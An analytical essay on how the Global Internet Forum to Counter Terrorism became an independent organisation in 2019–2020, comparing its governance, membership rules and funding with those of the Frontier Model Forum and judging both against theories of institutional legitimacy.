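# GIFCT's restructuring and the legitimacy of industry safety consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum

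## What the two bodies are and what legitimacy means for them

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) and the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) are industry safety consortia, non-profit organisations that competing technology companies set up and fund to reduce a harm their products can cause. GIFCT deals with terrorist and violent extremist material online, and the FMF with dangers from the most capable AI models. Neither has legal power over anyone, so their influence depends on whether other people accept what they produce. People have long disagreed about whether to accept it.

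### GIFCT

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube launched GIFCT in 2017 (GIFCT, 2020). According to GIFCT's *About*, its mission is to prevent terrorists and violent extremists from exploiting digital platforms, and in September 2019, after the attacks in Christchurch, New Zealand, the founders announced that it would become an independent charity. In its annual report for 2025, GIFCT counted 39 members with more than five billion monthly users between them (GIFCT, 2026). By November 2026, it had 44 member companies (GIFCT, 2026).

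GIFCT's best-known tool is its hash-sharing database. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it lets a company recognise a copy of a video or image without receiving the file itself. GIFCT also activates an incident response framework when material connected with an attack may spread across its members' services. It did so 14 times in 2025, across seven countries. GIFCT's *News* lists four more activations between late September and late October 2026, after violence in Rome, Umhlali in South Africa, Bistrița in Romania and Kuching in Malaysia.

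Outsiders have to trust that members have correctly judged the material they flag to one another as terrorist or violent extremist, and that it doesn't include news footage, evidence of war crimes or lawful dissent. Someone whose video disappears from several services may have no way of learning whether a shared hash was involved.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in 2023. The FMF says Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and its *Membership* named the same six companies in mid-2025. Google (through YouTube), Meta and Microsoft, which helped found GIFCT, are therefore members of both bodies.

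The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has set itself three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information about both. It focuses on large risks to public safety, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) divides the work into four streams: biology, cyber risks, the security of AI systems, and developers' frameworks for managing dangerous capabilities. Under US tax law, the FMF is a 501(c)(6), the category for business associations, whereas GIFCT is a 501(c)(3), the category for charities. The FMF says it does not lobby.

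Membership is open only to companies that can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The FMF defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide deployment for at least 12 months. A company some months behind the leader can therefore still qualify. The FMF chose this wording to admit more companies than a test of the current state of the art would.

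With the FMF, outsiders instead have to trust that the practices it calls best are the ones that protect the public, not just the ones its members already follow. They also have to trust that members warn each other about dangerous flaws and keep information from the public only when it is better kept private. These claims are harder to test than GIFCT's. When a GIFCT member wrongly removes a post, the person who posted it may notice, but if an FMF member withholds a warning, outsiders may not notice until the flaw causes harm.

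### Why rivals cooperate on safety

The plainest reason is that the harm spreads beyond one company. In May 2022 a gunman murdered ten people in Buffalo, New York, and streamed the attack on Twitch. Kramer (2022) recounts in *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* that Twitch cut the stream within two minutes, but copies still spread on other services. Even such a fast response by one company was not enough. Members of GIFCT's board make the same point when they describe extremists who "hop between services". Similarly, a prompt that defeats one AI developer's safeguards may also work on a competitor's model, so the first company to find it has information the others need.

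Information of this kind is also expensive to gather alone. A small video site is unlikely to employ people who can recognise the propaganda of a dozen armed groups in several languages. It could strike a deal with each larger company, but 44 companies would need 946 separate agreements to link every pair, and a common body can replace up to that many with one. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), a philosopher and a political scientist, make a general version of this argument in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, which covers bodies such as the World Trade Organization. They argue that such bodies are valuable because they create norms and information that let members coordinate, lower the cost of dealing with one another, and give members a way to show that their promises are credible. Credible promises matter among competitors because a company that spends heavily on safety alone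 bears a cost that its rivals escape, and it will be readier to spend if it can see them doing the same.

Cooperation may also forestall regulation. Neither GIFCT's four published goals nor the FMF's three mandates include this, and motives are hard to prove, but the incentive is obvious. Legislators have less reason to write rules for an industry that they believe is handling a problem itself, and rules that the industry wrote are likely to be cheaper for it to follow. The members' enthusiasm for their own consortium is therefore weak evidence that the public should share it. The work can still be valuable, since companies can do a job well because they fear what will happen if they do it badly.

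### Two senses of legitimacy

"Legitimacy" has two senses. A body is legitimate in the normative sense if it has a right to other people's deference, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. A body can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. Many people might trust a consortium that has excellent public relations but hides its mistakes, while a well-run one might be unknown outside its industry. A survey can settle the sociological question, but the normative question requires argument, and it is usually the one in dispute. Critics who call GIFCT opaque and company-run would have the same complaint even if every internet user trusted it.

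Buchanan and Keohane speak of a right to rule, which includes issuing rules and penalizing disobedience. That is too strong for GIFCT and the FMF, which mostly supply information and advice. Deference is a weaker relation, but it also involves what Buchanan and Keohane call a content-independent reason, which is a reason to follow a rule whether or not one thinks that particular rule is good. A GIFCT member that removes a video because its hash is in the database, without having an employee watch it first, treats the database entry as a sufficient reason. A legislator who copies a safety practice into a bill because the FMF recommended it does the same with the recommendation. The normative question is whether the member, the legislator, and the people their decisions affect have good grounds for accepting this deference.

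Self-interest alone cannot make a consortium legitimate. Its members may all gain from it, which explains why they belong, but their gain gives outsiders harmed by its errors no reason to accept it.

### Why the standard is neither democracy nor perfection

Neither consortium is democratic, but Buchanan and Keohane reject democracy as a requirement for the legitimacy of global institutions. They argue that no world political structure exists that could give everyone an equal say, and that no worldwide public habitually debates common questions. They also don't require legitimate institutions to be fully just, because people disagree too deeply about what justice requires and because progress towards justice itself needs working institutions. A legitimate body can therefore be flawed, in which case the sensible response is to reform it rather than abandon it.

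They propose a standard in three parts. The first is the continuing consent of democratic states. The second consists of three criteria of substance:

- **Minimal moral acceptability:** the body does not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least controversial human rights.
- **Comparative benefit:** it delivers goods that people could not otherwise obtain, and no feasible alternative would do significantly better.
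- **Institutional integrity:** its conduct roughly matches its own stated procedures and goals.

The more of these criteria a body meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. The third part concerns knowledge. Outsiders can seldom observe directly whether a body meets the criteria, so it has to release the information they would need, justify its more controversial policies in public, and let them challenge the terms on which they judge it. Buchanan and Keohane compare a body that refuses these demands to a used-car seller who will not let a mechanic look at the car, which makes it reasonable for the buyer to assume the worst.

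They wrote all this about bodies that states create, so applying it to company consortia is an extension, though one with some support. Bernstein (2015), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non state global governance*, cites research that raises legitimacy concerns about private and mixed public-private governance. Keohane later adapted the standard to places that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, holds that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even without democracy or a fair agreement behind them.

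The first part of the standard, however, has no obvious counterpart in a consortium. A treaty body is accountable, at least formally, to governments that voters can remove, whereas GIFCT and the FMF are accountable to companies. The companies' consent is no substitute, because the people harmed by a wrongful removal or an undisclosed flaw are mostly not the ones consenting. The argument from infeasibility is also weaker here, because a national legislature can set up an AI regulator or give courts a say over removed content, while nobody can set up a world parliament. A consortium therefore faces a harder test of comparative benefit, since it has to compare well with public oversight that a government could realistically provide, as well as with no cooperation at all. The standard still seems usable, but without consent, a consortium's legitimacy depends far more on whether outsiders can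 see what it does and challenge it.

### Participation, procedure and accountability

A second set of terms helps to locate where a body is strong or weak. Fritz Scharpf, a political scientist writing about the European Union, separated input legitimacy, which comes from who takes part in decisions, from output legitimacy, which comes from how good the results are. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which comes from how openly, competently and fairly the body makes its decisions. Schmidt also observed that good results can partly make up for thin participation, and strong participation for poor results. Good procedure can't make up for either weakness, although bad procedure can discredit a body whose results are fine.

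GIFCT accepts much of this in its statement of principles. It wants a real-world reduction in extremist violence, and it says that achieving this in a way that protects human rights is "of equal importance". Under the criterion of integrity, critics may therefore hold GIFCT to its procedures as well as its results.

Accountability is one part of good procedure, and people often confuse it with openness. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defined it as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has a duty to explain its conduct, the forum can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In this scheme both consortia are actors, despite having "Forum" in their names, and the forum is whoever can call them to account. A body that publishes a report is being open, but it meets only the first of these conditions. It is not accountable if no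 one is entitled to question the report or if bad answers have no consequences.

It also matters who holds an institution to account. Buchanan and Keohane observe that the World Bank was traditionally very accountable to its largest donor countries, and that this could entrench its faults. Similarly, a consortium whose members fund it and sit on its board may be thoroughly accountable to them but hardly at all to anyone else.

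### Five questions for both bodies

These ideas reduce to five questions about normative legitimacy, which apply to GIFCT and the FMF alike.

1. **Who decides?** This is the question of input. It covers who sets the definitions, priorities and membership rules, and whose interests those people represent. In both bodies an Operating Board of company representatives has this role, although GIFCT's *Governance* also provides for outside advisers.
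2. **Who can object?** An objection has force only if someone has to answer it. The people with most reason to object may be neither members nor advisers.
3. **What does the body disclose?** Outsiders need enough to judge both its results and its mistakes, in a form they can use. Some secrecy is defensible when publication would help attackers, but then the body owes an explanation of where it draws the line.
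4. **Who checks?** A body's description of its own work is a starting point. Somebody independent, with access to the underlying records, has to be able to find it wrong.
5. **What happens after a failure?** Correction and redress for the injured person are one half of the answer. Consequences for whoever was responsible are the other.

Good results do not settle whether a consortium is legitimate, as an invented case shows. Eight payment companies pool a list of accounts that fraudsters use, and within a year their losses fall from £50 million to £30 million. Of the list's 10,000 entries, 9,800 are correct. One of the other 200 is a bakery's account. One employee at one company added it without a second opinion, and the same morning the bakery loses card payments at all eight. Its owner receives no notice and finds nobody to complain to. The companies publish the fall in losses but not the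 number of errors, and no outsider has examined the list. Months later another employee notices the entry and quietly deletes it, and the bakery receives no apology or compensation.

The scheme produces good results, and the bakery's owner might agree that it prevents more harm than it causes. She can still deny that eight companies had any right to close her business without a hearing or a remedy. In real life, no one outside the eight companies could confirm that the other 9,800 entries were correct, either.

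## How GIFCT became an independent organisation

GIFCT was not a separate legal entity for more than two years after its launch. Its four founders built it in stages between 2016 and 2020, responding at each stage to terrorist attacks and to governments that wanted them to do more.

### A shared database and then a forum

In early 2016 the large platforms were wary of a common list of terrorist material. They already used shared hashes to block images of child sexual abuse, but people broadly agree on what those images are and not on what counts as terrorism. *The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) quotes a technology officer who feared that once governments heard of a central database, "they would all come knocking".

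By the end of the year the companies had changed their minds. Douek, a legal scholar, says this was because the public had turned against technology companies and because European legislators, after the attacks in Paris and Brussels, threatened to pass laws unless the companies adopted "voluntary" measures. *Fighting Terror with Tech*, by GIFCT leaders Chowdhury Fink and Saltman (2025), similarly describes mounting pressure in 2016 from the EU Internet Forum (which the European Commission had launched the previous December), the UN Security Council's counter-terrorism directorate, the G7 and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries. They also recall that the companies' cooperation began informally, when representatives at these meetings compared notes in the hallways and over coffee because they had nowhere else to do it.

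The four companies announced the hash-sharing database on 5 December 2016. Facebook would host it, according to RFE/RL's *Social-Media Giants Team Up To Curb Terrorist Content* (2016). The companies had not yet created a body that could make decisions, and the terms in Google's *Partnering to help curb the spread of terrorist content online* left nearly every decision to the individual company. Each would choose which hashes to contribute, starting with the most extreme images and videos it had removed. Matching content would not be removed automatically. A company that found a match to another's hash would review the content under its own definition of terrorist content and handle any appeal itself.

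The companies launched GIFCT on 26 June 2017. Their joint announcement, published by Microsoft (2017), linked the forum to the EU Internet Forum, discussions with the British and other governments, and the conclusions of recent G7 and European Council meetings. They planned to improve the database, commission research, and share their knowledge with smaller companies, officials and civil society groups. Amber Rudd, then the British Home Secretary, welcomed the launch the same day in the Home Office's *Social media companies to form a Forum to Counter Terrorism* (2017), and so did the head of the UN directorate.

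Google was GIFCT's first chair. By the end of 2017, the database held 40,000 hashes and seven more companies had joined it. The Hill's *Social media giants restructure counterterrorism effort into independent group with staff* describes GIFCT before the restructuring as mainly a database and not an official organisation.

### The Christchurch attack and the Christchurch Call

On 15 March 2019 a white supremacist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. Facebook reported that it removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours. It blocked 1.2 million of them during upload, which means about 300,000 got onto the site before being removed. YouTube reported that people uploaded new copies at a rate of one per second just after the shooting.

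The attack also exposed a gap in the database's rules. Chowdhury Fink and Saltman explain that, until then, its contents had to relate to people and groups on a UN sanctions list that covers Al-Qaeda and ISIS. The attacker, a lone white supremacist, was not on the list, so GIFCT made an exception for material from this attack. Within 48 hours the database held more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video. Few people would have objected to blocking this video, but an informal group of companies had widened its own rule in two days, and it was bound to face harder cases.

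Two months later, on 15 May, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, led the adoption in Paris of the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments by governments and companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. The Call's part in GIFCT's restructuring is less direct than later accounts suggest. In its text, the companies promise to coordinate their efforts, "for instance by investing in and expanding the GIFCT", but not to make it independent. Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter also published nine steps they would take, which Microsoft's *The Christchurch Call and steps to tackle terrorist and violent extremist content* lists in full. Five are for each company to take alone and four are joint, including a protocol for emergencies, but none changes how GIFCT is run.

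New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT) nevertheless describes the Call as "the driving impetus" for the reform and credits it with giving GIFCT "independent status and dedicated resourcing". This is plausible, even though the Call's text asked for less, because the leaders were due to meet again at the United Nations in September, in front of the world's press, and the companies needed progress to report.

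The companies had other reasons to restructure GIFCT too. In April 2019 Australia had passed a law under which companies that were slow to remove "abhorrent violent material" could face very large fines, and their executives could go to prison. In Washington, Max Rose, who chaired a House subcommittee on counter-terrorism, had been pressing the companies to put GIFCT on a formal footing. Chowdhury Fink and Saltman also emphasise a practical problem. GIFCT was outgrowing what four companies could manage between them, and a separate organisation could assess applicants more consistently than other technology companies could. The Call was probably the immediate trigger for the restructuring and the strongest single reason for it, but the companies might have needed something similar anyway.

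### The announcement of 23 September 2019

Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer and GIFCT's chair for the year, presented the companies' plan at a meeting of heads of government during the UN General Assembly in New York. MFAT's *Significant progress under Christchurch Call announced at UN Leaders’ Week* describes the promised organisation as a "fully resourced, fully staffed, legal entity".

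GIFCT (2019) published the details the same day. An executive director would run the organisation, raise its money and deal with its board and advisers, supported by technology, counter-terrorism and operations teams. The staff would help platforms prevent abuse, coordinate their response to attacks, and support research. Working groups that included officials and civil society would address specific problems, such as the effects of algorithms and the legal obstacles to sharing data. The mission also expanded to include violent extremist content as well as terrorist content, as Ardern pointed out in her statement (reproduced in Scoop's *Progress made on eliminating terrorist content online*).

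The companies stated that "GIFCT governance will reside with the industry-led Operating Board." The board would "work closely" with an Independent Advisory Committee (IAC), which would have a chair from outside government and members from governments, intergovernmental bodies and civil society. A larger Multi-stakeholder Forum would receive regular updates and give feedback to the board and the director.

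The eight advisers that had already signed up were all governments or intergovernmental bodies: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Canada, New Zealand, Japan, the European Commission and the UN directorate. The companies said that rights specialists, researchers and others would follow. The United States was willing to advise the companies that would carry out much of the Christchurch Call, although it had declined to join the Call itself in May. RNZ's *Christchurch Call* (2019) reports that the White House cited freedom of expression and of the press when it declined.

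At a press conference with Sandberg, Ardern also told reporters that company representatives would make up the board and that governments and civil society would advise it. Sandberg talked about the database, to which members had by then contributed about 200,000 hashes. The World Economic Forum's article on the press conference, *New watchdog funded by tech giants will fight against online extremism*, calls the new body an "independent watchdog" and also reports that the four founders would fund it. "Watchdog" was a poor choice of word because the plan gave GIFCT no power to investigate its members.

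Amazon, LinkedIn and WhatsApp joined at the same time. Microsoft owned LinkedIn and Facebook owned WhatsApp, so Amazon was the only one of the three not owned by an existing member.

Jordan Carter, the chief executive of InternetNZ, told RNZ that it was a good idea to make GIFCT "a more stable and well-funded organisation", because the work that followed from the Call needed an institutional home. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that took part in the New York meeting, was more doubtful. Company representatives had assured it that the new GIFCT would include civil society far more, but EFF said it was "unclear to us just how independent it will be". An industry-led board would still govern GIFCT, social media companies would still provide most of the money, and civil society's role seemed limited to the committee and the forum.

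### From the plan to a working organisation

Over the following months the companies registered GIFCT in the United States as a 501(c)(3) charity and began looking for an executive director. GIFCT described the registration as complete in an undated notice that appears to come from late 2019. The tax authority's ruling may have come much later. Holdings' *Global Internet Forum To Counter Terrorism Inc*, a profile compiled from tax data, dates the ruling to October 2021.

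In February 2020, fifteen human rights and civil liberties organisations, including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and EFF, wrote to GIFCT's four founders to say that they would not apply to join its advisory committee. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), which also signed the letter, published it. The groups wrote that civil society's presence on the committee would be "window-dressing" unless GIFCT changed course. They also objected that governments had taken a direct part in the negotiations over GIFCT's future, while civil society had been "a barely consulted afterthought".

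On 23 June 2020, GIFCT (2020) named Nicholas Rasmussen as its first full-time executive director, to start six days later, and announced a committee of 21 members. Rasmussen had directed the US National Counterterrorism Center under Presidents Obama and Trump, after a long career in government. He was not a technology executive, which counted in favour of GIFCT's independence from the companies. But his government background was less likely to reassure the fifteen groups, whose greatest fear was that governments would use GIFCT to get lawful speech removed.

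Seven of the 21 committee members represented national governments, one the European Union and one the UN. The other twelve came from outside government, eight of them from universities or research institutes. None of the fifteen organisations that had signed the letter was on the committee. Some members meant to speak for the public, such as Anjum Rahman of the Inclusive Aotearoa Collective in New Zealand, who hoped to "strongly represent civil society voices". But many of the best-known organisations that defend free expression had stayed away. The committee met for the first time that week, and its brief was to help set priorities and assess performance.

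### Four meanings of "independent"

By mid-2020 GIFCT was routinely calling itself independent. Independence can mean at least four things here, and the restructuring achieved some of them much more fully than others.

The first is **legal personality**, which GIFCT now had. A registered non-profit can sign contracts, employ people, hold money, be sued and outlast the departure of any one founder. Before, someone with a complaint about GIFCT could only take it to the companies. American law also requires a charity to serve a public purpose and expects its directors to put the organisation's interests ahead of their employers', although outsiders can rarely tell whether they do.

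GIFCT also had the beginnings of **its own staff**. Rasmussen was in charge of "all day-to-day activities and operations", which the founders had previously shared among themselves. This helped small companies that wanted to join, since they no longer had to ask their larger competitors to assess them. But this kind of independence is limited, because the board of an American non-profit normally appoints the director and can dismiss them. The director therefore has good reason to stay close to what the board will accept.

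GIFCT could now hold and spend money in its own name, but its only source of income was the companies. According to GIFCT (2022), the four founders had funded it from the start, and other members began to contribute only in 2021. Cause IQ, which compiles charity filings, lists GIFCT's annual returns from 2020 onwards as the type that private foundations file. In US tax law, private foundations are typically charities that rely on a few donors rather than on the wider public. A founder that disliked what GIFCT was doing could therefore strain its finances by giving less.

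The founding companies kept control of GIFCT after the restructuring. Chowdhury Fink and Saltman state that the four founders became the Operating Board, and that the board's representatives then set up the advisory committee. The committee that was supposed to bring in outside views was therefore created by the people it would advise. GIFCT's *About Our Leadership*, a page written after Rasmussen arrived in 2020, still describes an executive committee of senior representatives from the four founders, which met twice a year to set strategy and was chaired by Microsoft. In 2020 the founders held all the decision-making power, though other members have since gained up to two elected seats on the board.

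### A real concession, or the same control in a new form

People who regard the restructuring as a concession can point out that the companies did much that they had not promised in May 2019. The Call committed them to invest in GIFCT and expand it. About a year later, they had given it a legal identity, a director from outside the industry, a wider mission and a standing committee that included seven governments. They also carried out the main parts of the September plan within nine months, which is quick for an agreement among four competitors. Rose, who had pushed for the change, called the announcement "an important step in the right direction", but added that it was only the beginning.

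Ardern's aims support this reading. She wanted the companies to act because, as she told reporters in New York, "they're the ones who ultimately need to change policies". After the attack, her government had been left "scrambling to respond" to the video, with no settled list of people to call. An organisation with permanent staff and an agreed emergency procedure directly addressed that problem without requiring the companies to give up their votes.

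On the other reading, the companies gave up very little and gained a good deal. Douek argues that in arrangements like GIFCT, rivals cooperate in a way that "lessens public pressure without increasing public accountability". Forming an institution makes the companies' decisions look more legitimate, whether or not anyone outside can check them. In the terms used earlier, the companies gain sociological legitimacy but not necessarily normative legitimacy. Facebook and Google had already cited GIFCT before a US Senate committee as evidence that they were behaving responsibly. Douek was writing in February 2020, before the appointments, and reserved judgement on the plan because it lacked the details that would show whether oversight would be meaningful.

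The critics are right that the founding companies kept control of GIFCT after it became "independent", as the companies had said they would in their own announcement. But that doesn't make the concession a sham. Governments had mainly wanted an organisation that could act quickly and that they could talk to, and they got one. The rights groups, which wanted a check on what the companies removed, got little beyond an invitation to advise.

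It is also hard to say who should have had the founders' votes instead. Governments were the obvious candidates and had the leverage to ask for board seats, but the fifteen groups objected to them even as advisers, because officials could pressure the companies to remove legal speech. Government members would have made the board less dependent on the founders but, to these critics, more dangerous. Seats for civil society would have avoided that problem, but the September 2019 plan offered none.

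## Boards, membership and money

GIFCT and the FMF each have an Operating Board of company representatives, but they fill the seats differently. GIFCT reserves seats for its founders and lets the other members elect a few more directors. Each FMF member appoints its own director, which is workable because so few companies can join.

### GIFCT's founders and elected directors

Four companies founded GIFCT, and three of them, Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, still sit on its board, according to its governance page. The fourth, X (formerly Twitter), is missing from that page without explanation, although it still appears on an older page that GIFCT (2022) has not updated. X seems to have kept its seat into 2024, because tax data for that year compiled by Grantable, a grants database, list Nick Pickles, then a senior X executive, as a director. Only the other three founders remained on the board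 by July 2025, when GIFCT (2025) published its annual report for 2024. The same report lists X among the members that used the hash-sharing database or were connecting to it, so a founder can leave the board without losing access to GIFCT's tools.

The remaining seats are "At-Large" seats, which GIFCT's members fill by annual election. The board added these seats when it rewrote its bylaws in 2024. In December 2025 the members elected the chat service Discord and the live-streaming service Twitch to serve for 2026. GIFCT (2025) presented their arrival as part of its commitment to human rights, because its 2021 human rights impact assessment and its advisory committee had both recommended a board wider than the four founders. After the assessment, the companies took about three years to change the rules and more than four to seat anyone new.

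The founders still have three of the five votes, assuming that each director has one. The advisory committee's chair has had a seat without a vote. The founders may soon lose their majority. In November 2026 GIFCT reported that it was opening another At-Large seat, and that candidates had presented their plans to its 44 members while voting was still under way. A third elected director would leave the founders with half the votes, which is normally enough to block a proposal but not to pass one. They would keep other advantages, since their seats never come up for election and they have supplied the last three chairs (Microsoft in 2024, YouTube in 2025 and Meta in 2026).

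The elected directors have also changed the board's character less than their number suggests. Amazon owns Twitch, so Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft hold four of the five seats, and Discord holds the other. GIFCT's membership page lists Facebook, Instagram and Meta separately, as it does Microsoft, LinkedIn and GitHub, so the 44 members have fewer than 44 owners. If every listed brand votes, the largest companies have several votes each in elections meant to give everyone else representation.

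A wider board is still an improvement. A gaming or chat company has different problems from a video site, and members who disagree with the founders now have directors they can vote out. But the change addresses a complaint from smaller companies, and people whose posts GIFCT's members remove have no more say than before.

### What GIFCT asks of applicants

An applicant to GIFCT must ban terrorist or violent extremist activity in its public rules and be able to handle users' reports and appeals. It must publish regular transparency reports and publicly commit to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out companies' responsibilities to the people they affect. GIFCT also expects "a desire to explore new technical solutions" and support for civil society groups that challenge extremism, though both are harder to measure than to claim.

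The membership conditions do change some companies. According to GIFCT's report for 2024, four platforms produced their first transparency report while working towards membership, four made a public human rights commitment, and two improved their policies on terrorism. These modest gains matter because outsiders can hold a company to a policy it has published. However, they are mostly changes to documents, and a company with a good appeals policy may still ignore appeals.

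Until 2025, two outside organisations helped applicants to meet the criteria: Tech Against Terrorism, which advises smaller platforms, and BSR, a consultancy on responsible business. BSR's work with GIFCT in 2024 included human rights reviews for 11 platforms. GIFCT's own staff now run the whole process through a Membership Advisory Program, and BSR continues to provide training. In the report for 2024, Ghayda Hassan, who then chaired the advisory committee, wrote that the change would make admission more transparent and, she hoped, more efficient. It also removes outside scrutiny, since the people who judge whether an applicant is ready now work for GIFCT, which counts new members among its main achievements.

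GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) records seven new members, the most in any year, including TikTok, Snap, Roblox and the AI developer Anthropic. This growth makes the shared tools more useful. But Hassan also wanted GIFCT to reach platforms "at higher risk and with less interest in regulation", and a platform that tolerates extremists has little reason to join if it must publish reports and submit to a review. GIFCT could lower its standards to bring such platforms in, but membership would then mean less. GIFCT tells companies on its membership page that joining improves their "credibility with policymakers, users, and civil society", which is an offer of sociological legitimacy. That offer is fair only if the criteria are demanding and somebody checks that members continue to meet them.

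### The Frontier Model Forum's founders and directors

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023. According to the launch text on the FMF's website, the founding companies would decide its charter, governance and funding, and an advisory board would guide its strategy. Chris Meserole became executive director that October, and the next employee joined in March 2024.

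The FMF has one class of voting member, and each voting member appoints one director, according to its tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, which the data site Siviq reproduces. Amazon and Meta therefore gained the same power as the four founding companies when they joined. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six directors, one from each member company.

The FMF's members are therefore more equal than GIFCT's, but the organization is more closed to outsiders because only frontier developers can choose its directors, whether through elections or to fill vacancies.

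On its tax return, the FMF counted four of its five voting directors as "independent", which could easily mislead. On the form, the word means that a director receives no pay from the organisation and has no reportable business dealings with it. An OpenAI executive appointed by OpenAI can qualify, while Meserole, whose salary the FMF pays, apparently does not. The FMF also has a conflict-of-interest policy under which directors sign an annual statement and some disclose their financial interests and family ties. Such a policy would catch a director who steered a contract to a relative. The more important conflict is part of the FMF's design, because directors oversee work on how their own employers should behave.

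### A test that few companies can pass

The FMF compares an applicant's model with those that have been in wide use for 12 months, so the standard for membership rises as models improve. A company applying in January 2027 would need a model better than everything already in wide use in January 2026, and a model that easily qualified a year earlier might now fail.

The definition also leaves room for judgement. The Frontier Model Forum bases the comparison on "a range of conventional performance benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments" but does not specify which ones. A model may lead in programming and trail in biology, so whoever chooses the tests can decide the result. The published criteria mention no outside assessor, so an applicant is asking a body that its competitors control to accept it as their equal.

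Capability is only part of the test. The fuller criteria that the Frontier Model Forum published in 2024 also require a company to:

- acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them;
- have safety reviews that can delay or suspend the release of a model;
- support safety research, including evaluations by third parties;
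- take part in the FMF's activities and help to fund it for at least three years.

These are sensible conditions, and requiring that a review be able to stop a release goes further than a promise to "consider" safety. But members must also pass a capability test, which excludes universities, civil society groups, small safety companies and the many businesses that build products on other companies' models. All six Forum members are American, whereas GIFCT's members include Dailymotion from France, MEGA from New Zealand and the Polish site JustPaste.it.

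A narrow membership makes sense for sharing secrets. Information about a flaw in the most capable models is mainly useful to developers of similar models, and a warning is less likely to leak from a small group than from a large one. This reasoning does not extend to the FMF's work on best practices, which can shape what regulators expect of non-members. A smaller developer might be expected to follow a practice designed for a company with thousands of employees, without having had any say in it. The safety criteria also keep out capable but careless developers. This protects the FMF's reputation, but the companies with the most to learn from its members may never hear from them.

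### Who pays

The table gives the main figures from the tax returns, in millions of dollars. GIFCT's figures are for calendar years and come from Grantable. The FMF's are for the year to June 2024 and come from Siviq's copy of its return.

| | GIFCT 2022 | GIFCT 2023 | GIFCT 2024 | FMF 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3.77 | 3.27 | 3.21 | 2.00 |
| Spending | 4.10 | 4.20 | 3.31 | 1.03 |
| Total assets at year end | 6.08 | 5.12 | 4.88 | 1.01 |

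Both bodies are tiny compared with the companies that fund them. GIFCT's income fell by about 15 per cent in two years while its membership grew, and it spent more than it received in all three years. It has since found at least one funder outside the industry. The Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, a German political foundation, gave it a grant in 2025 towards a report on AI and groups such as terrorist organisations.

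GIFCT asks members for contributions scaled to their revenue. Its report for 2024 describes a leadership tier for members giving more than $750,000, while the rest make voluntary contributions below that amount. The report does not show how much each member gave. If Meta, Microsoft and YouTube each gave at the leadership level, they supplied at least $2.25 million of the $3.21 million total, or 70 per cent. If X did so as well, the other 29 members together gave at most about $207,500.

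Membership dues made up all but $1,096 of the FMF's first-year income. They came to $2 million when the FMF had four members for most of the year, and its annual report lists revenue of $3 million for the following year, when it had six. Both totals are consistent with a flat fee of $500,000 per company, although the FMF has not published its fee. Equal fees are better for independence than a scale on which the richest member pays most, because no single company becomes indispensable, though each of six members still provides a sixth of the budget.

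Kramer doubts that GIFCT has "the power and incentive to challenge its members" when those members fund it and the founders' employees govern it. The sums involved make the doubt reasonable. One leadership contribution is more than GIFCT spent in 2024 on events, working groups, incident response and the hash-sharing database combined, and one $500,000 fee was more than the FMF's entire payroll in its first year. Even if no member makes a threat, a director planning next year's budget knows which companies it depends on, and may choose a general report on good practice over one that compares members by name. The director may not see this as a concession, since comparing members would also make it harder to get them to cooperate.

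This argument is based on incentives and does not show that any contributor has used its money to influence either body. Both also have some protection against such pressure. GIFCT's assets at the end of 2024 would have covered nearly 18 months of spending at that year's rate, so it could survive the loss of a large contributor for a while. The FMF's three-year commitment makes it harder for a company to threaten to withdraw its money whenever it dislikes a draft. Spreading contributions more widely would protect GIFCT more. If its 44 members had contributed its 2024 income in equal shares, each would have paid about $73,000, which is more than some small platforms could afford but very little for most large ones.

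The published accounts also lack the detail outsiders would need to trace the money far. GIFCT's report lists $489,000 of spending under the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, its academic research arm. The tax data show grants of the same total, but only $275,000 went to King's College London, where the network is based. The other $214,000 went to the Online Harms Foundation, a charity connected with Tech Against Terrorism. There may be a simple explanation, such as one label covering two kinds of work, but the report does not give one. The FMF told the tax authority that no independent accountant had audited or reviewed its first year's accounts, which is common for a new organisation with a small budget.

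### What the two tax categories permit

A 501(c)(3) organisation must serve a charitable or other public purpose. In return, donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. It may not support or oppose candidates for office, and it may lobby only within limits. Those limits are much tighter for a private foundation, which pays a penalty tax on most lobbying spending. Cause IQ classes GIFCT as a private foundation, so the tighter rules appear to apply to it. Private foundations also face strict limits on business dealings with their major donors, a useful safeguard for a body funded by large companies.

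A 501(c)(6) organisation exists to advance the common interests of a line of business. ProPublica's *Association For Competitive Technology*, a profile of another technology trade group, gives the official description of such organisations as "created for the improvement of business conditions". Gifts to them are not deductible as charity, although companies can usually deduct their dues as a business expense. These organisations may lobby for their members without limit, and the main tax consequence is that members cannot deduct the share of their dues that pays for lobbying.

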